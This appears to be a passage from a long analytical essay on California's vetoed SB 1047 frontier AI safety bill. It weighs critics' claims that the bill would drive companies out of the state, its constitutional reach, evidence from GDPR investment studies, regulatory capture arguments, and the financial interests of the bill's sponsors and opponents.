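The closest comparison is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The EU budget funds it, and the Act charges developers no fee. Its powers are much wider than the Division's would have been. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's, but the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. California's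 legislature would have had to pass a new law to overturn the agency's threshold.

The EU does charge the largest online platforms for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05 per cent of worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok sued over how the Commission calculated the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set the method. SB 1047 left the method for its fees entirely to the Division, so California might well have faced a similar lawsuit.

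California avoided most of these questions when it passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General handles penalties. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill required companies to explain how they managed catastrophic risks but did not prescribe particular standards. The Department of Technology, which would have first housed the Division, can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

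## Would AI companies and investors have left California?

Critics predicted that AI companies would leave California rather than accept these duties and officials. Y Combinator and the AI start-up founders who signed its letter wrote in June 2024 that companies elsewhere would escape the bill, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener quoted the line in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called it inaccurate, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz correctly answered that the bill's text contained no such rule, but this did little to help the firm's case.

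### The predictions

Large companies gave similar warnings. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024). In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. The letter also quoted Lofgren's fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have avoided the bill's duties, which fell on whoever trained a model, and most large American start-ups are already Delaware corporations. Companies do change their legal home when they dislike a state's courts, and Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2025 that it was moving its main business from Delaware to Nevada, but changing registration does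 not move staff.

Andreessen Horowitz offered the most evidence that companies would leave. In its August letter, the firm noted that California ranked only ninth among states for new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs. These figures covered the whole tech industry in a period of heavy layoffs, so they are weak evidence about AI. The firm also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that were moving or expanding elsewhere. Apple announced a $1 billion campus in North Carolina in 2021, but had not built it by 2024 and kept its headquarters in Cupertino. The article the firm cited for HP was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company, which moved to Houston to cut costs and recruit staff. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. High costs do push some jobs out of California,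 but none of these cases involved rules on AI.

The think tanks had argued in June that even a small migration of start-ups could hurt California's revenues, because the state relies heavily on taxing capital gains, and NVCA repeated the point in August. The top state rate is 13.3 per cent, while Texas has no personal income tax. Since the tax generally depends on where the seller lives, a founder with a $1 billion gain could save about $133 million by settling in Texas before selling. A few such departures would cost the state a great deal, but founders who would move for money already had a far bigger reason to do so than SB 1047, because their companies would have paid for the bill's audits and paperwork.

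NVCA's own figures also show how attractive the state was. It reported that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020. About 850 of them raised $31 billion in 2024, an average of roughly $36 million each, which is well below the cost of training a covered model.

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that companies would flee, but it opened by praising California's "unique combination of engineering talent, world-class universities, and entrepreneurial zeal". The August veto letter, which NetChoice (2024) also published, used similar words. Companies tolerate the state's taxes and rents because of these advantages, which a single company cannot take with it when it leaves. One of the advantages comes from regulation. California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, so engineers can move freely between rival companies,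 and many scholars credit that rule with part of Silicon Valley's success.

### Would moving have put a company out of reach?

Wiener wrote that the bill worked the same way as California's privacy law, but the privacy law expressly covers companies that do business in the state. In the enrolled text of the bill, a developer was a person that performs the initial training of a covered model, and neither that definition nor the one for "person" mentioned a place. A cyberattack counted as a critical harm only if it hit infrastructure that mattered to California, but the clause on biological and other weapons had no such limit. Read literally, the bill would have covered a model trained in Texas that someone used in an attack in Paris.

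| Developer | Y Combinator's reading | Wiener's reading | Literal reading of the enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in California | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Based in Texas, selling to Californians | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Based in Texas, no business in California | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A court would probably not have read the bill literally. California courts presume that the legislature does not intend its laws to apply outside the state unless it says so clearly. Andreessen Horowitz cited this presumption and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving.

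In the same letter, the firm argued that the bill unlawfully interfered with interstate commerce and exceeded the state's territorial power. This is in tension with the claim that companies would leave California, since moving would not have helped developers if the bill applied to them everywhere, and a bill that applied only within the state would hardly have exceeded its power. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and the firm could have said that the bill tried to reach too far and that the courts would limit it. But then companies considering a move would have had to count on a lawsuit that nobody had yet brought.

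The firm's objection that the bill regulated development itself was stronger. A company gains little by moving its headquarters to avoid a law about products, because the law applies wherever its customers are. It may be able to avoid a law about training, however, by moving its laboratory. A company with both its staff and its computers in Texas could have argued that California had no authority over what it did before training, even if it later sold the model to Californians.

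That company would still have faced the rules on release, including the risk assessment, the safeguards and the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk. It would have escaped at most the earlier duties, such as the cybersecurity measures and the written protocol, and it would have needed to do much of that work anyway to show that the release was safe. Moving only the computers would have protected it less. The leading laboratories already trained many of their models in other states while the people in charge worked in San Francisco. On Wiener's reading, a company could have escaped the bill completely only by giving up its business in California as well, which is why he told Fortune (2024) that the prediction that companies would leave was a "tired argument".

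The drafters could have settled SB 1047's geographic reach in one sentence, as New York's legislature did in the frontier AI bill it passed in June 2025. That bill applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A similar sentence in SB 1047 would have made Wiener's reading explicit, answered Y Combinator's objection and removed the best example from the investors' constitutional argument.

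### The Commerce Clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct this trade even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts apply it most strictly to state laws that favour local businesses. SB 1047 treated Californian and outside developers alike, so a challenger would mostly have relied on the less strict test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

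In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its plant in California, so that the fruit would carry Arizona's name. The company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona. It said that courts should uphold an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose unless the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's supposed local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz's summary of the test left out "clearly", which gives the state the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

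The firm added that a majority of the Supreme Court had recently reaffirmed this view in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Six justices did endorse weighing burdens against benefits in such cases, but the firm did not mention that the pork producers lost, 5–4. All nine justices also rejected the producers' broader claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

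An AI developer might have done somewhat better than the pork producers. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, but one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral objection to cruelty. Judges are more used to weighing safety. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long lorries after a trial produced strong evidence that they were as safe as shorter ones.

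A developer would have needed comparable evidence that SB 1047 did almost nothing for safety. Andreessen Horowitz called the benefits "essentially nil" because federal law already punished people who made biological weapons or carried out large cyberattacks. But SB 1047 aimed to make those crimes harder to commit, so a judge could easily have found some benefit. A challenge to the whole bill might have survived the first stage of a lawsuit but would probably have lost.

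The firm had a much stronger argument about developers with no connection to California. The pork law applied only to meat sold in the state, whereas SB 1047's wording covered models trained anywhere. A Texas laboratory without Californian customers would have had a very good case. Its victory would not have struck down the whole law, because the enrolled text required courts to keep every application that remained valid. The law would probably then have covered roughly what Wiener said it did.

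The constitutional objection would have been even weaker if, as Y Combinator read the bill, it covered only Californian companies. The dormant Commerce Clause mainly protects outsiders who cannot vote out the legislators responsible, and most of the bill's burden would have fallen on people who could.

Chamber of Progress also predicted a free-speech challenge, arguing that code is speech and that the bill restrained it in advance. That argument would have applied equally to companies that stayed in California.

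### What privacy laws did to investment

The best evidence that regulation can drive investment away comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared funding for European and American technology companies before and after that date. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates a law's effect as:

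effect = (change in the EU) − (change in the US)

Using about 21,700 venture deals from July 2017 to September 2018, economists estimated that the GDPR had cut the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6 per cent and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6 per cent. The effect was largest for companies up to three years old. The estimates assume that without the GDPR, funding would have followed the same trend in the EU and the United States. The economists had only four months of data from after the law took effect, and their estimate of the jobs lost ranged from about 3,600 to 29,800.

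Later work supports the direction of these results. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, added companies in the rest of the world as a second comparison. It reported considerably smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and the start of enforcement. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the economists now had almost a year of data from after enforcement began.

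*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to cover 2014 to 2019 and separated investors by location. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent relative to deals in the US, and the money invested fell by 13.15 per cent. The declines among European investors were smaller and not statistically significant. American investors became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. In a revised analysis, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depended heavily on data with those that did not, which helps separate the law's effect from general European weakness. They found a 19.2 per cent relative decline in rounds with American investors and no European ones.

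Some of the measured gap may still reflect an American boom. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that the raw number of deals American investors made at home rose from about 200 a month in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR, while their monthly deals in the EU fell from around 80 to 50. The economists adjusted for other influences, but their method is least reliable when one side is booming for unrelated reasons.

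These studies complicate Wiener's argument about moving, because European companies lost funding relative to American ones even though the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. One likely reason is that a young American company can start with American customers and deal with European law later. A frontier AI company sells across the United States from the beginning, so it could not easily postpone complying with California law.

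The larger problem with the comparison for the critics is that the GDPR applies to companies of almost any size that handle personal data, and it hurt the youngest ones most, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated a handful of very large developers. SB 1047 might still have affected small companies indirectly. Jia, Jin and colleagues argued that European start-ups faced extra uncertainty because they depended on how large platforms chose to comply with the GDPR. Start-ups that build on other companies' AI models would have been in a similar position if SB 1047 had slowed the release of those models.

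The European studies also found that foreign investors retreated while local ones mostly stayed. In California, the main AI investors were already local. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator would have understood the new law better than almost any investor outside the state, so they would have had less reason to pull back than Americans investing in Europe did.

California's own privacy law is a closer precedent, though the evidence from it is less rigorous. The legislature passed it in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. Economists working for the state estimated that companies might initially spend up to $55 billion complying with it. NVCA's figure of $159 billion invested in Californian AI start-ups starts in 2020. Wiener was therefore right that predictions of ruin had failed before. But the total does not show whether the law reduced investment, because investors might have put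 in even more without it.

Regulation does not always reduce investment, because its effect depends on which companies it burdens. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) studied areas where the federal government had reduced its policing of monopolies. Venture investment per start-up fell there by about $683,000 a year, or 27 per cent of the average, and fewer investors took part in each round. Antitrust law mostly restrains established companies, so start-ups may be worth more where the government enforces it.

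### Withholding products instead of moving

Andreessen Horowitz also pointed to Apple and Meta, which had announced in the summer of 2024 that they would hold back AI products from the EU because of its regulations. The firm drew a parallel with SB 1047 because the bill resembled the EU's AI Act, for example in its definition of AI. But neither company cited the AI Act as its reason. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. Meta's main difficulty was with privacy rules on using Europeans' posts to train models.

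Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about nine months after the announcement. Meta withheld some models for longer. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that could process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there.

Both companies kept their offices and customers in Europe and withheld particular products, which is much cheaper than moving. Companies would therefore have been more likely to withhold models from California, as Lofgren feared, than to leave the state. But a San Francisco company that withheld a model from Californians would still have been subject to SB 1047, because the bill also covered models that developers used only in-house.

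Threats to leave are also easy to make. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. That does not prove he was bluffing, because the Act was still a draft that lawmakers could change.

### California's position since the veto

Newsom signed a narrower frontier AI law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Figures from before the law took effect provide a baseline. His office said at the signing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In 2024, the state had 15.7 per cent of American job advertisements in AI, compared with 8.8 per cent for Texas, and companies in the San Francisco Bay Area received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI.

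Investors did not avoid California in the law's first months. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. Crunchbase estimated global venture funding that quarter at about $300 billion, so these two San Francisco companies received about half. Their share is weak evidence of where new companies were starting, and it overstates California's economic gain, because AI companies spend much of their money on data centres in other states.

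Some companies and people did leave. In February 2026, SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, bought xAI, a leading AI developer from Palo Alto. Musk had announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, after Newsom signed a law about schools and transgender pupils. Around the end of 2025, several technology billionaires moved themselves or some of their businesses out of California. A union had proposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, the day the AI law took effect. A comparison of California before and after that date will therefore combine the effects of the proposed tax and the AI law.

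Leaving California also became less useful as other states passed their own AI safety laws. In 2026, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the three strongest in the country. The other states' laws make it harder to say what would have happened in 2025, when SB 1047 might have been the only state law of its kind.

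Researchers could not infer SB 1047's effects from the 2025 law even without these complications, because that law was lighter and did not include annual audits or a ban on risky releases. Investors in Europe also reacted much more to the GDPR's enforcement than to its adoption, so a few quiet months in California are weak evidence of how investors will respond. SB 1047 would have applied to perhaps ten companies at first, most in the Bay Area, while the first GDPR study drew on thousands of deals. If one of those ten had moved to Texas, critics could have reported that a tenth of the industry had left, but nobody could have shown statistically whether the law, taxes or the founder's politics was the cause.

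## Who stood to gain from the bill or from its defeat?

The investors who warned that start-ups would leave California also thought the bill would benefit the large companies that stayed. Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture", and the newsletter From the New World predicted that it would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups". Critics also accused one of the bill's sponsors of planning to profit from the rules it had helped to write. Supporters pointed to the AI investments of the bill's most prominent opponents.

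### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler gave regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry might want subsidies or fixed prices, but the benefit most relevant to SB 1047 is rules that keep newcomers out. Companies with a lot at stake organise better than a public whose members each lose a little, so legislators hear more from the companies.

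Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier loads where farmers owned many lorries, and lighter loads where railways carried freight over short distances, on which lorries could compete. He accepted that some rules hurt the industry they govern, as whiskey taxes hurt distillers, but he considered such cases exceptional.

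Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulation, added a second group in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported Sunday closing laws for liquor shops on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. A similar alliance helped shape the 1977 federal clean-air law. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted every new power plant to install scrubbers because this reduced the advantage of cleaner western coal.

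Critics were already applying this theory to AI before Wiener introduced his bill. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. A month later, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He thought some people sincerely feared AI, while certain chief executives hoped for rules that would shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Altman's proposal gave him some reason to think so, because a licensing requirement directly controls who can enter a market. SB 1047, however, came from a legislator and three nonprofits, and its final text required no licence.

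### Would compliance have cost small developers more?

Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" because large companies have "armies of lawyers and lobbyists". In August, a16z made the same complaint about the annual certification, writing that start-ups would have to pay for expensive outside counsel, but it did not estimate the cost. It added that even well-funded start-ups have little money left for lawyers after paying for computing. It cited a news story that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year, though OpenAI could still afford lawyers.

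Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. A developer would have needed a written protocol, a complaints channel and an annual audit whether its model cost $110 million or $1 billion to train. Suppose these cost $4 million, and that testing added half of one per cent of the computing bill:

| Computing cost of the model | Compliance cost | Share of computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Nothing, because the bill would not cover the model | 0% |
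| $110 million | $4.55 million | 4.1% |
| $1 billion | $9 million | 0.9% |

The $4 million and the half per cent are invented, but any large fixed cost would produce the same pattern. In this example, a challenger just above the threshold would bear more than four times the burden of an established company as a share of its spending. The bill was regressive in that sense, but only among companies that could already spend $100 million on one model. For a company trying to catch up with Google, the $110 million training cost would be a much bigger obstacle than the $4.55 million compliance cost. A developer below the threshold would have gained a slight advantage over its larger rivals.

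Midha's charge would have been stronger against the spring versions of the bill, which had no $100 million training-cost threshold. He argued that the threshold did not help because large companies would lobby over how to calculate training costs.

The enrolled text would also have given established companies an advantage that critics seldom mentioned. Courts could have compared developers' protocols, so a new frontier developer would have had to measure up to practices that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had designed around their own staff and budgets.

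Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that start-ups would have suffered most if the bill had discouraged Meta from publishing its most capable models. They would have had to rent access from companies that kept their models closed. The AI Alliance predicted in September that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". In that case, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have gained, while Meta, just as large an incumbent, would have lost.

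### What OpenAI, Google and Meta did

Korte and Gardiner (2024) report in *Big Tech and the little guy* that the largest companies kept quiet in public for months and let trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress "do the talking". Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did. It cautioned that a company does not necessarily support everything its trade group does.

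Google and Meta also wrote letters in June. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, told Assembly members and Newsom's staff that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent a five-page letter on 25 June. He wrote that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because the industry and governments had not yet agreed on how to test models for safety (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Sherman also argued that the bill might narrow the market to a handful of models and hurt start-ups' ability to compete. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, was making the same argument about start-ups as Y Combinator. The Assembly's judiciary committee recorded Google as opposed unless the bill was amended,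 Meta as having concerns and IBM as opposed outright.

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, after Wiener had weakened it. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were national security matters and states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. It thought states could deal with deepfakes or bias in hiring. OpenAI endorsed three federal bills, none of which would have imposed safety duties on it. The bills would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law, given researchers more access to computing and funded AI education.

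Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies overseeing safety protocols for weapons risks. But its objection was to who would oversee them, and it did not claim that the tests, audits or incident reports were unworkable or too expensive.

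The trade groups opposed the bill more strongly than their members did. In late August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to vote no on a bill that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix, and pointed out that many Chamber members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. When the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto in September, they wrote that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". But the enrolled text asked for reasonable care and penalised only developers who had broken its rules.

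### What the companies' opposition disproves

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the campaign came largely from anonymous supporters of the bill, took the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta as proof that the talk of regulatory capture was "exactly wrong". Opposition from three companies that were supposed to benefit is good evidence against Stigler's version of the claim, in which the industry itself acquires the regulation. The industry did not acquire this bill, and when Wiener looked for help with it, he found it among nonprofits.

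Their opposition does not prove that the bill would have left competition alone. A company's net gain from a rule is roughly

net gain = extra profit from weaker rivals − cost of complying − cost of the precedent.

The last term covers the stricter laws that might follow the first one. Google could have expected the bill to hurt smaller rivals more than itself and still have opposed it, because the other two costs were larger. The opposition shows that these companies probably did not expect to gain overall.

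Regulated companies can also influence a rule after someone else has proposed it. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* repeated Wiener's remark that his August amendments had answered the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". A company that the bill would have covered therefore influenced its text. But most of the changes it obtained reduced every covered developer's duties or the state's power over them. Those changes would have made it cheaper to enter the market, whereas a cartel would ask for rules that made entry more expensive.

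Share prices offer another test. If investors expected the bill to entrench the leading companies, those companies' shares should have fallen when Newsom vetoed it, and if investors expected it to cripple them, the shares should have jumped. Astral Codex Ten noted that Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average on the next trading day, as did the Nasdaq index. A prediction market had put the chance of a signature at 33 per cent, so the veto should have moved prices by only about a third of the bill's full effect.

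The test could have detected only an enormous effect. Suppose the bill would have cost Alphabet $1 billion a year, and investors valued that loss at $20 billion. A third of $20 billion is about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's $2 trillion value in September 2024, and its shares often move that much in a day for no obvious reason. The share prices are evidence against predictions that the bill would ruin the big companies, but they cannot show whether a start-up would have found it harder to compete with them.

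### The Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan

Critics suggested that the bill's sponsors, rather than AI companies, might be the "bootleggers", the parties who would profit from the regulation. One of the three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that regards AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy is closely associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donors' money. Fortune (2024) reported that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote "EA just doing EA things" when he saw a list of the bill's supporters that included groups funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

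Ball wrote that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for its lobbying arm, described a smaller role, saying that the sponsors gave technical advice and that "Wiener and his staff made the final call". Sponsors in California commonly supply text, and a legislator can accept most of a sponsor's draft and still decide what goes in the bill, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

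Ball also noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, an issue on which Wiener was a leader, and suggested that this long relationship explained his stance on AI. The grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had allies in common, but not that anyone paid for the bill.

From the New World called the center "SBF-funded", after Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers traced $6.5 million in 2022 payments to the center. By the time Wiener introduced the bill, Bankman-Fried was in jail awaiting sentence for fraud and could not have gained much from AI regulation in California. In August, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* claimed that the bill served only its sponsors' "billionaire donors", whose beliefs it called unscientific. Those beliefs, even if mistaken,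 do not show that the donors stood to make money from the bill.

The critics missed a financial link that would have served their argument better. Tallinn and Moskovitz, both donors to AI safety groups, had invested in Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. Tallinn led the company's first big funding round in 2021. The two had a financial reason to support the bill if Anthropic would have gained more from weaker rivals than it lost in compliance costs, and a reason to oppose it if not. Google's incentives depended on the same comparison.

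The most specific charge was that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, could profit from a market the bill would create. Pirate Wires (2024) made the charge on 19 July, three days after Gray Swan, an AI safety company he had co-founded, announced its public launch. By then the bill required annual third-party audits, and Gray Swan sold tools for assessing and protecting AI models. Hendrycks had defended the bill online when Wiener introduced it, and had testified for it before the Assembly's judiciary committee on 2 July.

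Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like those an accounting firm does, which check whether a company did what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer these audits and that he had no part in any such work. Pirate Wires answered that an accounting firm would still need test data, which a product like Gray Swan's could supply. It also noted that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy adviser, although he had called himself simply an adviser. Pirate Wires corrected its article twice, once for wrongly claiming that the Frontier Model Division could choose the auditors.

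On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks had "decided to divest his entire financial stake" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity, to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. The company added that it took no position on SB 1047 and that its business did not depend on the bill. In November, Fortune (2024) still reported only that Hendrycks had said he would divest. Astral Codex Ten wrote after the veto that he had done so. It put the equity he gave up at about $20 million, but added in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The larger sum was equity in Elon Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks advised. He says he turned that equity down.

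Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he held shares in Gray Swan, a safety company, and campaigned for a law that would have made safety testing compulsory for some of the richest companies in the world. He was right about the audits, because the bill did not ask auditors to judge for themselves whether a model was safe. But his answer did not address the tests developers would have had to run before release, where Gray Swan's products would have been more useful. Still, the bill would have covered perhaps ten companies at first, and Gray Swan hoped to sell to AI developers of every size. Hendrycks had also been warning about AI risk for years before he had anything to sell, and if he did divest, he gave up any profit from the shares without changing his view.

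SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, also endorsed the bill and fits Yandle's theory better. Astral Codex Ten read the union's letter to Newsom as mainly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. Actors had a financial interest in slowing AI down, but SB 1047 would not have protected anyone's voice, so they would have gained little from it beyond a precedent.

### The opponents' investments

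a16z did not hide its interest. In the August letter it described itself as having more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, and offered these as evidence of its expertise. If the bill had raised costs for those companies, or deprived them of open models to build on, the firm would have lost money. In his interview, Midha praised one of them, Mistral, for publishing its models.

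Transformer reported that a16z and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI. If the bill had protected OpenAI from competition, as the investors claimed, those stakes would have become more valuable. They opposed it anyway, presumably because they had more invested in OpenAI's competitors, though Transformer did not give the size of either stake. Investors in that position would have good reason both to worry about barriers to entry and to exaggerate them.

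Fei-Fei Li received the same scrutiny. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds models that work with three-dimensional scenes and had a16z among its backers. Her August article in Fortune against the bill influenced members of Congress, and Nancy Pelosi cited her as one of the world's leading AI thinkers. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress had mentioned her billion-dollar company or its backing from a16z.

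Fortune should have told its readers. But SB 1047 would probably not have applied to World Labs, because the company had raised about $230 million by September 2024 and was unlikely to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model soon. Academics without companies were also making her objections about university researchers and open models at the time. The same blog post, which supported the bill, speculated without evidence that Pelosi opposed it because of her family's AI shares or her daughter's political prospects.

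### Lobbying money

California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their lobbying spending every quarter and list the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reported that Google spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, the quarter in which the Assembly voted on SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. According to LAist, that was nearly 90 times what Google had spent in the same months of 2023, and the company had never before spent more than $1.3 million in a quarter.

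The $10.7 million should not be counted as spending against SB 1047, because Google was also fighting AB 886 that summer, a bill that would have forced large platforms to pay news publishers. AB 886 threatened Google's main business and is a much likelier reason for the surge. In the first half of the year, when Google had already begun to lobby against SB 1047, it spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter on all its lobbying.

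The figure most often available for a16z also doesn't measure what the firm did in Sacramento. The firm spent about $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024, but this was federal lobbying for all its interests, including cryptocurrency and defence (*a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* describes the disclosures). The $10 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety doesn't measure the sponsors' campaign either, because the center also paid for research.

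Both sides have since raised far more. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees opposed to strict state AI laws, with more than $100 million. Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three committees that support candidates who favour AI regulation, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. A leading AI company funding a campaign by people who sincerely want regulation looks much more like Yandle's alliance than anything in the record of SB 1047. Anthropic is harder to classify as a bootlegger or a Baptist, because its executives claim to share the campaigners' beliefs.

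### Motive and truth

A conflict of interest matters most when readers have to take somebody's word for something. How much a claim tells them depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make it if it were true:

weight of the claim = P(claim made if true) ÷ P(claim made if false).

If an investor would have warned of disaster whatever the bill contained, his warning is little evidence about the bill itself. a16z's statement that early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training was a claim of this sort, because the firm had a clear reason to make it and outsiders could not inspect private companies' accounts. Google's prediction about innovation and Gray Swan's assurance about its future products deserve the same caution.

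This ratio does not matter for arguments that readers can check for themselves. Although a16z and Hendrycks both had money at stake, both had read the bill correctly. Anyone could check a16z's claim about the wording of the shutdown clause against the July text, and Hendrycks's comparison of the audits to an accountant's against the section on audits.

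## Why did some libertarians and technology companies support it?

On 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly's final vote, Elon Musk posted on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, but said he had argued for more than 20 years that governments should regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that the bill would probably affect Musk personally, since xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

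The bill's opponents doubted Elon Musk's motives for supporting it. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, suggested that Musk was leaving California and then backing a law that would hurt the state, although Musk's company xAI was still based in Palo Alto. Thierer found it hypocritical that Musk called himself an advocate of regulation after a decade of dodging federal car-safety officials. Musk's post expressed worry about AI but did not discuss any particular provision, so it is little evidence of whether the bill was well written.

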